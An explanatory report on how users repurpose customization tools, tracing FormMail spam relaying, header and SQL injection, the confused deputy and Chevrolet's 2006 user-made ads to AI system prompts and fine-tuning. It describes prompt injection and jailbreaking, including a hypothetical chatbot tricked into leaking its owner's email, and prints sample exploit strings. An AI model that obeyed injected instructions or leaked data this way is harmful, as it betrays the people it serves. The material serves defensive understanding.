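# How users misuse the tools that let them customize an AI model's outputs

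## Customization interfaces and what it means for misuse to be predictable

Many companies that sell AI products let customers shape what the model produces. A customer may fill in a template, write standing instructions for a chatbot, or pay for extra training of the model on their own examples. Most people use these tools roughly as the company hoped, but a few use them to make things the company would have refused to make. People misused customizable tools in this way well before AI. Spammers, for example, used a 1990s web-form script to relay bulk mail. Whether a company can predict such misuse depends a good deal on which tools it offers and how many people can use them.

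### From developer to user

Suppose a greeting-card company wants its website to write birthday verses. Training a language model (a program that learns to produce text from a vast number of examples) would cost too much, so the company pays for access to one. The firm that trained the model is the developer. The card company, which offers the model to the public in its own product, is the deployer. The customer who types "Grandma, turning 80, loves fishing" is the user. One firm can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

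Other writers name these parties differently. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith call the companies in the middle "operators". OpenAI calls them "developers". The EU's AI Act is the most likely to confuse readers, because it applies "deployer" to someone who uses an AI system for more than private purposes. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the card company would be a "provider", and a dentist who used its site to send cards to patients would be the deployer. In this report, the deployer is always the company whose product the public sees.

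### Templates, system prompts and fine-tuning

A customization interface is any part of a product that lets users set how the system behaves or what it produces, beyond asking it single questions. A template, which is a fixed output with blanks, gives users the least control. On a card template, for example, the customer sets the name and the occasion, while the company controls the layout, the surrounding words, the logo and where the card appears. This is safe if the blank is a menu, which works as an allowlist (a list of permitted values; the system rejects everything else). A free-text blank accepts any words, which then appear next to the company's name. Many deployers add a blocklist, a list of forbidden values, but it lets through anything nobody thought to forbid.

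A system prompt gives users more control. It is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the model reads before every conversation. These instructions can be minor. One line from Anthropic's own prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, reprinted by Lawfare, a site on law and security, tells the model to leave out bullet points and bold type when someone asks for that. If the card company let customers write such instructions ("You are a retired sailor and answer only in rhyme"), each customer who wrote them would have made a custom chatbot without changing the model.

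In OpenAI's version of this, the "GPT", a builder can add more than instructions. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the builder can attach up to 20 files for the chatbot to draw on, turn on web search or image generation, and connect it to outside services. OpenAI is now phasing out GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date. Their replacement, plugins, will keep this kind of interface in use, since they also combine reusable instructions, files and connected apps.

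A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. It also leaves in place the model's safety training, the part of training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The deployer can also keep a filter, a separate check that blocks inputs or outputs flagged as harmful. The developer's rules also outrank the user's. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one in a conflict. The Model Spec itself, OpenAI's published rules for its models, still leaves a lot of room within these limits. The October 2025 version tells the model to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). An instruction that makes a chatbot sneer at the card company's customers might fall into none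 of them.

Fine-tuning is the deepest form of customization because it changes the model's weights. It trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Several companies have sold it as a service in which the customer supplies the data and the company keeps the weights. Google Cloud offers this for its Gemini models. Customers upload pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and Google suggests 100 pairs or more. They can instead supply prompts and up to 16 scoring functions, and the service trains the model towards answers that score well. The resulting model combines the original with newly learned parameters. Someone who trained a model on 200 of their grandfather's letters could get text in his style without writing any instructions.

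Fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged for everyone else, and the company can still filter the training data and the answers. But it can weaken the model's safety training, which is stored in the weights that fine-tuning changes. It is also harder to inspect than simpler kinds of customization. A moderator can read a name in a blank at a glance and a system prompt in a minute, but may not be able to tell what several hundred training examples will teach the model. OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service to new training jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page.

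### What counts as adversarial repurposing

Adversarial repurposing is the deliberate use of a customization interface for a purpose its deployer did not intend and would reject. A customer who uses the card company's birthday tool to print a threat under the company's logo is repurposing it adversarially. Using the tool to write a retirement poem is also unintended, but it doesn't count as adversarial because the company would welcome it.

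The nearest legal concept is broader, covering honest mistakes as well as malice. As worded before an amendment of July 2026, the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, objects that this definition leaves open whose intention counts. The Act's preceding definition weakens that objection by tying "intended purpose" to the provider, as stated in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The objection is stronger when a user has built a chatbot and published it for others, because it is then less obvious who the provider is.

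Several other things can produce the same ugly card. One is an accidental failure, where the customer enters an innocent name and the model still writes something cruel. A better model would make such failures rarer.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its rules through conversation, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page that a user asks an AI assistant to summarize. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people often confuse the two. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety measures built into the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, proposes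 treating the model in such an attack as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The user is the victim in the web-page example, whereas in adversarial repurposing the user carries out the misuse, through a control that the deployer provided on purpose.

Stolen accounts are a separate case. The thief may well write an abusive system prompt, but the deployer's first remedy is better login security.

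These categories can overlap. A user who pastes a jailbreak into a system prompt, where it applies to every later conversation, is both repurposing the interface and jailbreaking the model. Separating them still helps in choosing a remedy. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction by listing "misuse violations" separately from direct and indirect prompt injection.

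### Four questions inside "predictable"

Saying that a company should have seen misuse coming can mean at least four things. It can mean that the company should have known misuse would happen at all, or that it should have known how soon, whether in hours or in years. It can also mean that the company could have estimated what share of all use would be misuse, or that it could have predicted the form: which blank people would misuse, with what content, and against whom.

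A company can know the answer to one of these questions without knowing the others. The card company might be nearly certain that someone will put an obscenity in the name field during the first week, and expect it on fewer than one card in a thousand. It might still have no idea that a crowd will send one local politician four thousand mock birthday cards. Knowing that misuse will happen is reason enough to build an off switch. But the company needs to estimate how much misuse there will be to decide how many moderators to hire, and it needs some idea of what form the misuse will take to write a filter.

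### The chance of at least one misuse

Whether misuse will happen is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose each of N users misuses the tool with the same small probability p, and no user's conduct affects another's. One user behaves with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N behave with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one misuse is what remains:

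1 − (1 − p)^N

Take p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 30,000. Then 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05, and the chance of at least one misuse is about 95%. With the same p, other numbers of users give:

| Users (N) | Expected number of misuses (N × p) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The two right-hand columns are easy to mix up. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gets about 1. This is the expected number of harmful outputs per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

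The same calculation can be used to estimate when misuse will first occur. If one user in 10,000 misuses the tool and 1,000 new users arrive each day, the chance that at least one has misused it passes 50% on day seven and reaches 95% on day thirty. The share of users who misuse it stays at 0.01% however many arrive, so misuse can be both nearly certain to occur and very rare. The formula does not predict what form the misuse will take.

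Real users do not all have the same p. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula for queries to a model, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which gives each query its own probability. For a given average, unequal probabilities can only raise the chance of at least one event, so the simple formula underestimates that chance. Uncertainty about p has the opposite effect. If a company thinks it equally likely that p is 2 in 10,000 and that p is zero, its average is still 1 in 10,000, but its chance of at least one misuse among 30,000 users is about 50%. The 95% figure applies only to someone who knows p, which hardly anyone does before launch.

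The formula's assumption that users act independently fails worst, because users copy each other. Suppose user number 10,000 is the first to misuse the tool and posts a screenshot with instructions. If one in a hundred of the next 20,000 users tries it, there will be about 200 further misuses, whereas the company, relying on the formula, expected three in total. The screenshot may also attract people who had no interest in birthday cards, so N grows along with p. Even the first user may have copied a trick that worked on another company's product.

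Users also coordinate. Suppose the 30,000 users form 300 groups of 100, and each group acts as one, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of misuse. The expected number of misuses is still three, but the chance of any misuse falls to about 3%. A company with users like these could run for months without trouble and then have a hundred misuses at once.

### Prevalence and failure under testing

Prevalence is the share of all uses, or of all user-made items, that are misuse. These two shares can differ greatly. For example, one abusive chatbot among 10,000 is 0.01% of the items, but if popular, it may account for several percent of the conversations.

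Published figures on AI safety often give an attack success rate instead of prevalence. Testers attack a system on purpose and report the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or another program) counts as successful. Prevalence is measured against everything people do with the product, not just attacks. It equals the share of uses that are attempts at misuse, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. If 90% of attempts succeed but only one use in 10,000 is an attempt, prevalence is 0.009%. If only 2% succeed but one use in ten is an attempt, prevalence is 0.2%, about twenty times higher. For example, a free-text name field with no checks fails every test, but its prevalence of misuse is low because nearly every customer types a name.

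The success rate in that product is for real users' attempts, which testers may not reproduce. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates testers measure often cannot support even a comparison between two systems. A measured rate depends on which harmful goals the testers chose, which attacks they used, how the judge defines success, and whether an attack counts as one try or as the best of many. Their analysis covers attacks through prompts, including system prompts, and through settings, but not fine-tuning.

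Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. When they took one answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. One user who tries many times, or many users who each try a few times, will find harmful outputs that a quick test misses.

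Deployers can correct for part of this. Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones to much larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. But the test queries came from the same source as the larger set, and the simulated attackers did not adapt as users who share methods do. A company also can't learn from testing the model how many of its customers will try to misuse it.

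## FormMail: a web form's address field becomes a spam relay

A web page can show a contact form, but a program on the server has to turn what the visitor types into an email. FormMail, a free script that Matt Wright wrote in 1995, did this for any form on any page. Website owners could customize it without editing its code by putting settings into their own pages, but spammers later found that they could send settings to the script too.

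### An address in a hidden field

A florist who wanted orders by email would build a form with boxes for the customer's name and message. She would then add a hidden field, a line in the page's code that browsers do not display:

```
<input type=hidden name="recipient" value="orders@florist.example">
```

When a customer pressed the button, the browser sent this address along with the message, and FormMail mailed the message there. The script's manual, *FormMail* (Wright, 2002), lists the recipient as the only field every form had to contain. Optional fields set the subject line, the page the customer saw next and the background colour.

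Keeping the address in the page let one copy of the script serve many people. For security reasons, a company hosting websites for hundreds of customers might not want them running their own programs on its server. It could instead install FormMail once and let every customer use it for their forms. The script's overview page, *FormMail details*, recommends it as "the perfect system-wide solution" for such hosts.

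But a hidden field is hidden only on the screen, and anyone could send the script a request with a different address without opening the florist's page. The host's mail server would deliver the message because it came from a program on the same machine. According to Guilmette and Mason's *Anonymous Mail Forwarding Vulnerabilities in FormMail 1.9* (2002), administrators typically let local users send mail anywhere, and FormMail counted as a local user.

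### From the first warning to the first spam

The first warning about the recipient field came within two months of the script's release. In *SECURITY HOLE*, Phillips (1995) quotes Wright as doubting that FormMail had a security hole and welcoming anyone who wanted to check. Phillips found that the script passed the contents of the recipient field to the server's command line, and he used the flaw to make a site running FormMail mail him one of its system files. He warned about break-ins but did not mention bulk mail.

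FormMail 1.6, released on 2 May 1997, became the widely used version. Nobody seems to have recorded the first spam sent through it. Guilmette and Mason say only that people noticed the abuse sometime between that release and March 2001. In *Re: Http scanning for cgi based mail-relays*, Luyer (2001), an engineer at an Australian internet provider, wrote in July that spammers had been exploiting his clients' copies for almost six months. In *Re: CORRECTION to CODE*, Buchanan (2001), another administrator, remembered an incident "long ago". So the field may have been open to abuse for five years or more before spammers used it in large numbers.

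The public demonstration came on 10 March 2001, in Rawls (2001), in *CORRECTION to CODE*, a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq. A spammer had just abused Rawls's own web server, and he wanted to see how. He found a copy of FormMail on a Danish server and made it email him by pasting one line into his browser. The line was the address of the script, followed by his settings:

```
FormMail.pl?recipient=anyone@elsewhere.example&message=Hello
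```

The recipient of such a message could trace it only as far as the web server. To find the sender's own address, the server's administrator had to check its logs. Buchanan replied that the script had two faults: its only security check was easy to fake, and it took the recipient's address from the request. He advised writing that address into the script wherever possible.

Within a year, spammers needed no skill to carry out the attack. In January 2002, FormMail attacks ranked fifth in a top-five list from SecurityFocus, a security site. Lewis (2002), in *Re: Matt Wright FormMail Attacks*, thought that commercial spam software was now searching for copies of the script and testing them. Another administrator's filters were catching a few hundred spam messages a day from such scripts. Candreva (2002), in *RE: Matt Wright FormMail Attacks*, wrote that a spammer could send perhaps 20 or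 30 messages per request by filling the recipient field with addresses.

### Two checks that failed

The check that Buchanan called easy to fake relied on the Referer header, a line in which browsers normally report which page a request came from. FormMail compared this line with a list of sites whose forms were allowed to use the script. Guilmette and Mason describe three ways past the check. The simplest was to leave the header out, because the script accepted requests without one. A spammer whose software always sent the header could add the florist's web address to the end of his own page's address, after a question mark, because the script accepted a match anywhere in the line. A stricter comparison would not have helped much, since whoever sends the request also writes the header. Wright's manual later said that the check was "not a security check".

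Version 1.9, released in August 2001, relied on an allowlist of recipients. (The manual dates recipient checking to version 1.7; Guilmette and Mason say that versions before 1.9 had none.) The site's owner could list full addresses or whole domains. But the script tested only whether the submitted address *ended* with a permitted entry, whereas the mail server read the whole address by older and more complicated rules. If the list contained florist.example, all of these passed:

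| Address submitted | What the mail server did with it |
|---|---|
| `victim%elsewhere.example@florist.example` | Read the percent sign as an old forwarding notation and sent the mail on to the victim |
| `victim@elsewhere.example(florist.example` | Treated everything after the bracket as a comment |
| `<victim@elsewhere.example>florist.example` | Used only the address inside the angle brackets |
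| `victim@cheapflorist.example` | Delivered to an unrelated domain whose name has the same ending |

The instructions for version 1.9 told owners to put a symbol before each full address, which made the match start at the beginning. An owner who listed only full addresses and followed this advice was safe from the tricks in the table. But the allowlist did not cover the visitor's name and email address, which FormMail copied into the message's "From" line without removing line breaks. A spammer could enter a name that contained a line break, then "Cc:", then fifty addresses. The mail server treated the text after the break as a new header line and sent fifty copies.

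One copy still had to go to a permitted recipient, who might report the spam. On some servers, a spammer could avoid this by typing the permitted address in capitals. FormMail ignored case when it checked the address, but a case-sensitive mail server would find no matching mailbox and return the message, often to an account that nobody read.

FormMail also began every message with a fixed notice that the message contained the result of a feedback form. Guilmette and Mason assumed this notice was one reason spammers generally preferred other relays. But a spammer could use line breaks to write his own opening and then push the notice off the screen with blank lines. The same can happen to any template whose fields accept line breaks.

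Guilmette and Mason could not reach Wright by email or telephone before they published, but his manual of April 2002 cites their advisory. By then the script's default settings rejected all four addresses in the table. The defaults allowed only letters, digits and three punctuation marks before the @, and required the domain to match exactly. But many sites never installed the new version. In September 2002 spammers were still probing for the script, and Ziehe (2002), in *Re: new type of formmail probes*, reported two incidents on his network involving old copies of version 1.6.

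Hosts that shared one copy of the script among many customers had more trouble. Luyer called it "a real pain" to find criteria that made the script useless for spamming but still let it do everything legitimate users needed. Daviel (2002), in a reply on the same mailing list, pointed out that somebody would have to update a list of recipients for every new user. Another administrator had blocked any message going to more than four people. That limit would have missed most of the attempts Daviel had seen, which went to one or two.

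### Klein's contact form

Four years later the line-break trick still worked on other scripts. *A Forensic Analysis of a Distributed Two-Stage Web-Based Spam Attack* (Klein, 2006) describes an attack on a contact form that Klein had written about ten years earlier. Klein, who taught system administration, had followed Buchanan's recommendation and written the recipient's address into the script, so every complaint went to him. But the script placed the visitor's name and email address in the message header. A browser allows only one line in each of these form fields, but a program that imitates a browser can send any number. The spammer's program sent an email address followed by a line break and "Bcc:", the header for hidden copies.

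Klein received about 5,000 of these messages, each with hidden copies addressed to 380 to 390 other people, or nearly two million addresses in all. The targets had AOL accounts, and he estimates that his server sent only 15,000 to 20,000 pieces of spam, about one for every hundred addresses, before AOL began to delay his mail. He deleted the rest from the queue by hand.

Klein nearly missed the attack. The spammer had first sent a few trial messages to find out how the script formatted its mail, and Klein deleted them as a nuisance. Once the attack began, his spam filter removed most of the copies addressed to him. He noticed only because several graphs of his server's activity looked odd at the same time. The requests came from 259 IP addresses around the world, most likely through other people's misconfigured machines, so he could not trace the sender. After he repaired the script, strangers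 kept testing it almost every day.

Klein then checked how common the flaw was. He ran three web searches for email scripts and took the top ten results of each, which gave 21 different pages. Of the twelve he classified, seven offered scripts with obvious flaws of this kind, three had code that prevented the attack, and two were on perl.com, a site about the programming language Perl, and he assumed they were correct. He could not judge the other nine because they charged money, had dead links or were too convoluted. The sample is tiny, and it doesn't show how many websites used the flawed scripts. Still, website owners were most likely to copy the scripts that these searches found, and one of the flawed scripts was the first result of its search.

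Two of the seven flawed scripts tried to clean their input. One stripped out brackets and other special characters but left line breaks alone. The other removed the usual forms of line break but missed an unusual one. Klein's simple fix, which his own form had lacked for ten years, was to replace every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space in anything that might reach a header.

### Format-string bugs

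Other programs have gone unrepaired for nearly as long. In the programming language C, the function `printf` prints text from a pattern, which can contain markers such as `%s`, meaning "insert some text here". To print what a user has typed, a programmer should write `printf("%s", user)`, which gives the pattern first and then the text to insert. Many wrote `printf(user)`, which prints the same thing if the user types ordinary words. But it treats the user's text as the pattern, so any markers in it take effect. Some markers print the contents of the computer's memory and one writes to it, and a careful attacker can use them to take over the program.

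scut (2001), in *Exploiting Format String Vulnerabilities*, calls this a "channeling problem". Two kinds of information, data and control, share one channel, and special characters mark which is which. In Klein's form the special character was the line break. scut also lists the most exploited of these bugs that became public in 2000, with a column headed "years":

| Program | Years |
|---|---|
| IRIX telnetd | more than 8 |
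| wu-ftpd | more than 6 |
| screen | more than 5 |
| Linux rpc.statd | more than 4 |
| Qualcomm Popper | more than 3 |
| Apache with PHP3 | more than 2 |
| Three others | unknown |

scut does not explain the column, but it appears to show how long each bug had lain in the code. CERT Coordination Center's *Format string input validation error in wu-ftpd site_exec() function* (2000) supports this reading. It traces the bug in wu-ftpd, a program for transferring files, to the version of 1993, and dates its disclosure to June 2000.

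These bugs survived even though scut rates them "easy to find". According to scut, programmers had regarded them as ordinary mistakes and not as a security threat. The first ones became public in June 1999, people realized the danger a year later, and within months many more were found in all kinds of programs. FormMail's recipient field also apparently went years without trouble, and then was abused on a large scale once the method was known. A company that has offered a control for five years without trouble may therefore know only that nobody has tried to misuse it yet.

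### SQL injection and its cure

The best-known bug of this family affects databases. Programs query a database in a language called SQL, and often need to put a user's words into the query. A programmer can do this in two ways:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The first line pastes the customer's entry into the command. If she types Rose, she gets the orders under that name. If she types `x' OR 'a'='a`, her first quotation mark closes the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders. In the second line, the command is already complete, with a question mark as a placeholder, and the entry goes to the database separately. The database then searches for a customer named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds nobody.

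Programmers call the second form a parameterised query. Unlike the two scripts in Klein's survey, it doesn't depend on anyone guessing which characters are dangerous, because nothing in the entry can act as a command. Even so, parameterised queries took a long time to spread. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organizations that lost data to it in the 2010s. Better defaults made SQL injection rare only after a decade of such breaches.

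### The confused deputy

FormMail also had a problem that cleaning its input would not have solved. It could send mail through the host's server, and it did so for people who had no right to use the server themselves. Hardy (1988) named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

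Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want output there. It could refuse to write in its own directory, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and a list of protected names would need updating whenever someone added another. He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. The compiler, the confused deputy of his title, had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file.

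His preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging notes hands the compiler a token for one of his own files. The customer has no token for the billing file to hand over, so the compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden names.

FormMail was in the same position, because it used the host's right to send mail but let the visitor supply the address. The administrator in Help Net Security's *Unix Security* received complaints from hundreds of people about spam from his machine. He couldn't see how this was possible, since his web server didn't accept mail connections from outside. The spammers didn't need such a connection because FormMail ran on the server itself. A host could have borrowed Hardy's idea by giving each customer a number that stood for one address, and letting forms send only the number. Anyone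 who tampered with the recipient field could then have reached only the host's own customers. The host would still have had to strip line breaks from the other fields and issue a number to each new customer.

### Why the cure does not carry over to language models

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query. Programmers can use such a query to keep commands and data apart because a database treats them differently. A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of an attached file as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the file.

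Developers can make this less likely by training a model to prioritize instructions from the right source, marking outside text as data, or trying to detect attacks before the model reads them. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction the technology does not have. He is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He concludes that companies can reduce the risk but may never remove it, and that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable.

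David C judges from how current models work that there is "a good chance" no full cure will come. Either way, a parameterised database query works the same whatever the wording of the input, whereas training only makes a model more likely to follow the right instructions and can fail on wording that nobody tried.

He therefore recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He endorses the rule that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could use. He also recommends logging failed attempts, because attackers usually need practice. Klein's attacker did too, and the trial messages were Klein's only early warning.

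### Where the comparison with software bugs fails

Some customized AI products have the same flaw. Suppose the florist builds a custom chatbot, connects it to her email account and lets it answer customers. If a customer persuades it to send him her private messages, the chatbot is a confused deputy, because it uses the authority she gave it to carry out his request. Under David C's rule, the chatbot should not be able to open her mailbox while a stranger is typing to it.

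The comparison fails when the florist herself misuses the tool. If she writes a system prompt telling the chatbot to insult anyone who complains, she is putting a command where the deployer meant her to put commands. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop her, because her text would count as instructions. If the deployer treated her text only as data, it would no longer be offering custom chatbots.

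Limiting her chatbot's privileges can keep it from reading other people's files or sending mail in bulk, but not from insulting someone. An insult requires no privilege beyond producing text, which is the product's purpose.

A repair is also harder to define for system prompts, because nobody can list every acceptable one. The florist wanted orders to go to her own address, so a programmer could list the correct recipients and test whether the script kept to them. The closest parallel in FormMail's history is Luyer's shared copy, where spammers and paying customers used the same field and he had to find a rule that stopped the spammers without hampering the customers. Even he could check an address against a list, whereas a deployer has to judge what a piece of writing is for.

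Even a template, where the user supplies only data, has this problem. A parameterised query prevents text entered in a blank from running as a command, but it will store a threat just as it would a name, and the template will print that threat under the company's logo.

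## Advertising templates filled in by the public: Chevrolet in 2006 and Coca-Cola in 2015

A company that lets the public fill in an advertising template with its logo on it decides whose name goes on the result and whether anyone reads the text before it is published. Chevrolet and Coca-Cola made these choices differently in two campaigns that the trade press remembers as failures. In 2006 Chevrolet invited people to write captions for its commercials, received many that attacked its cars, and left them on its website. In 2015 Coca-Cola offered to turn unpleasant tweets into cheerful pictures, but stopped within days, after a news site got it to post passages from Hitler.

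### What visitors to the Tahoe site could set

On 13 March 2006 Chevrolet, a brand of General Motors, opened a website where anyone could make a 30-second commercial for the new Tahoe, a large sport utility vehicle (SUV). In *Chevy Tries a Write-Your-Own-Ad Approach, and the Potshots Fly*, Bosman (2006) reports that visitors chose from supplied video clips of the Tahoe in natural settings, such as a snowy mountain range or the edge of a waterfall. They picked one of eight soundtracks and typed captions to appear over the pictures. The site gave tips on writing a clear message, and entrants could win a trip or tickets to a concert or sporting event. Chevrolet hoped that people would email their commercials to friends.

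Visitors chose clips and music from menus Chevrolet had approved, but they could type their own captions. One visitor captioned the snowy wilderness clip with advice to enjoy it before global warming arrived. Another put a caption about the world running out of oil over a shot of the Tahoe crossing a desert. Chevrolet had chosen the footage to flatter the car, but a dozen words were enough to turn an ad into criticism of it.

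### How many of the ads were hostile

The contest drew more than 30,000 entries in four weeks. According to *Commercial Break* (Rose, 2006), the vast majority praised the Tahoe's folding seats, powered tailgate and relative fuel economy. The rest, including several by one contestant, brought up global warming, the war in Iraq and what a very large car might suggest about its owner.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the hostile entries. Ed Peper, Chevrolet's general manager, wrote on a company blog in early April that the "overwhelming majority" of the 22,000 entries so far were sincere. Adweek's *GM's 'User Generated Content'* quotes a report from the technology site CNET that hundreds of people had circulated thousands of hostile videos over a single weekend. Both claims could be true, since CNET's figure may include many copies of the same ad, and even 3,000 different attack ads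 would have been a small minority of the entries.

The mix was very different on YouTube. CultureBy's *Chevy Cocreation* (2006), a post on a marketing blog, counted about four dozen Tahoe ads there, most of them against the car. Bosman also found that the ads people shared most were not the ones Chevrolet would have wanted. Although misuse was a small share of the ads people made, it was a large share of what others watched, so the number of entries alone would not have explained the press coverage.

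The attack ads began to circulate widely on Friday 31 March, eighteen days after the site opened. The first may have been made much earlier, since a hostile ad goes unnoticed until someone shares it. Publicity may then have brought in more entries, both hostile and not. The site had received roughly 900 entries a day before Peper's post, and after it needed about 2,000 a day to pass 30,000 by the 10 April deadline, although any contest gets a rush of late entries. Some of the attackers also knew each other. When a forum for computer hobbyists reposted Bosman's article, one member congratulated the others on making the news, and another thought he recognized a forum member's work among the ads it quoted.

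### Leaving the attack ads up

A Chevrolet spokeswoman told Bosman that the company had expected critical entries and did not plan to remove them. Peper explained why in a blog post that Holtz quotes at length in *Chevy Tahoe kerfuffle*. The company had decided early on that bloggers would harshly criticize it if it censored ads because of the views they expressed. It did remove vulgar ads, and Peper was disappointed by how many there were. He answered the critics with facts about the Tahoe's mileage and its ability to run on ethanol.

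All these statements date from after the attack ads had become news, when "we expected this" was the most convenient thing to say. Holtz, a communications consultant, was inclined to believe Peper's account but acknowledged that some readers would dismiss it as an excuse. There is also some evidence against Peper's account. On 31 March the shopping blog Consumerist linked to an attack ad on Chevrolet's site. Consumerist reported in *Consumer-Made Ad Mocks Chevy* (2006) that the link was dead less than two hours later, and assumed that Chevrolet had taken the ad down. The link may have failed for some other reason, or an employee may have removed the ad before hearing of the policy.

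The screening for vulgarity may also have started late. Techdirt's *GM Slow To React... Or Right On Schedule With Create-Your-Own Ad Controversy?* (2006), published on 3 April, reports that General Motors had "started" to screen for offensive content. The ads that Rose lists as posted by contestants include one with an obscenity in its caption. So Chevrolet clearly had a policy of tolerating criticism by the start of April, but the only evidence that the policy existed in March is the company's own statement.

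Deleting the ads would have achieved little by then. Within hours of the link going dead, Consumerist's readers had found a copy of the same ad on YouTube, along with several others. Chevrolet had designed the contest so that ads would spread beyond its site.

The policy also affects whether these ads count as adversarial repurposing, since Chevrolet chose not to reject criticism of its cars. The vulgar entries clearly count. An ad about melting ice caps is a borderline case, but it would clearly count at a company that rejected such criticism.

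### Whether the contest sold any Tahoes

Rose calls the campaign a success "by any objective measure". By the end of April, when Chevrolet announced the winner, 629,000 people had visited the contest site, staying for more than nine minutes on average. Nearly two-thirds went on to Chevrolet's main website. For three weeks the contest sent more people there than Google or Yahoo did, and many of them asked for information or went on to dealers' sites.

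These figures are good evidence that the contest drew attention to Chevrolet. But they don't distinguish possible buyers from people who had come to laugh at the attack ads, or the effect of the contest from the effect of its television promotion. Chevrolet had bought an entire episode of the reality show *The Apprentice*, in which contestants competed to sell the Tahoe to dealers, and its commercials during the episode sent viewers to the site.

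Rose then reports that the Tahoe's share of the market for full-size SUVs reached nearly 30% in March, the month the contest began. In April the average Tahoe sold in 46 days, compared with almost four months a year earlier. But the 2005 Tahoe was an old design, while the contest featured a new model that had gone on sale in January. A redesigned car usually sells faster than the one it replaces, even without a contest.

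Tahoe sales in January were already 53% higher than a year before, according to General Motors' *GM Reports Deliveries in January 2006, Up 6 Percent* (2006). They were up 47% in February. The table compares the Tahoe with the GMC Yukon and the Cadillac Escalade, two other General Motors SUVs that were redesigned at about the same time but were not part of the contest. Each figure is the change from the same month of 2005, which the company adjusted for the number of selling days.

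| Month of 2006 | Tahoe | Yukon | Escalade |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +53% | −3% | −45% |
| February | +47% | −4% | +38% |
| March (contest opens on the 13th) | +20% | −6% | +45% |
| April (contest closes on the 10th) | +35% | +36% | +127% |

The Tahoe's biggest gains came before the contest. That doesn't mean the contest hurt sales, because March 2006 is being compared with an unusually strong month. GM explains in *GM March Sales* (2006) that generous discounts and large sales to rental firms had raised its figures for March 2005.

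General Motors' *GM April 2006 North American Deliveries* (2006) shows that in April the Yukon's sales rose as much as the Tahoe's, and the Escalade's rose far more. This comparison is also imperfect, because the new Yukon and Escalade reached dealers only in February, and by April their sales were in the surge that the Tahoe had already had. Still, their gains show that a new design could raise sales this much without help from the public.

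Supply may have affected sales more than advertising did. General Motors' *New GM Models Post Strong February Sales, Retail Sales Up 1 Percent* (2006) quotes a sales executive who had heard from dealers that the new SUVs were selling in less than a week on average. If dealers were selling the new model as fast as it arrived, more publicity could not have raised sales much until the factories built more. By early April, the company was increasing production. It delivered 10,126 of the new Tahoes in March, 10,607 in April and, according to General Motors' *GM Delivers 345,157 Vehicles In May 2006* (2006), 11,689 in May, when the contest was over.

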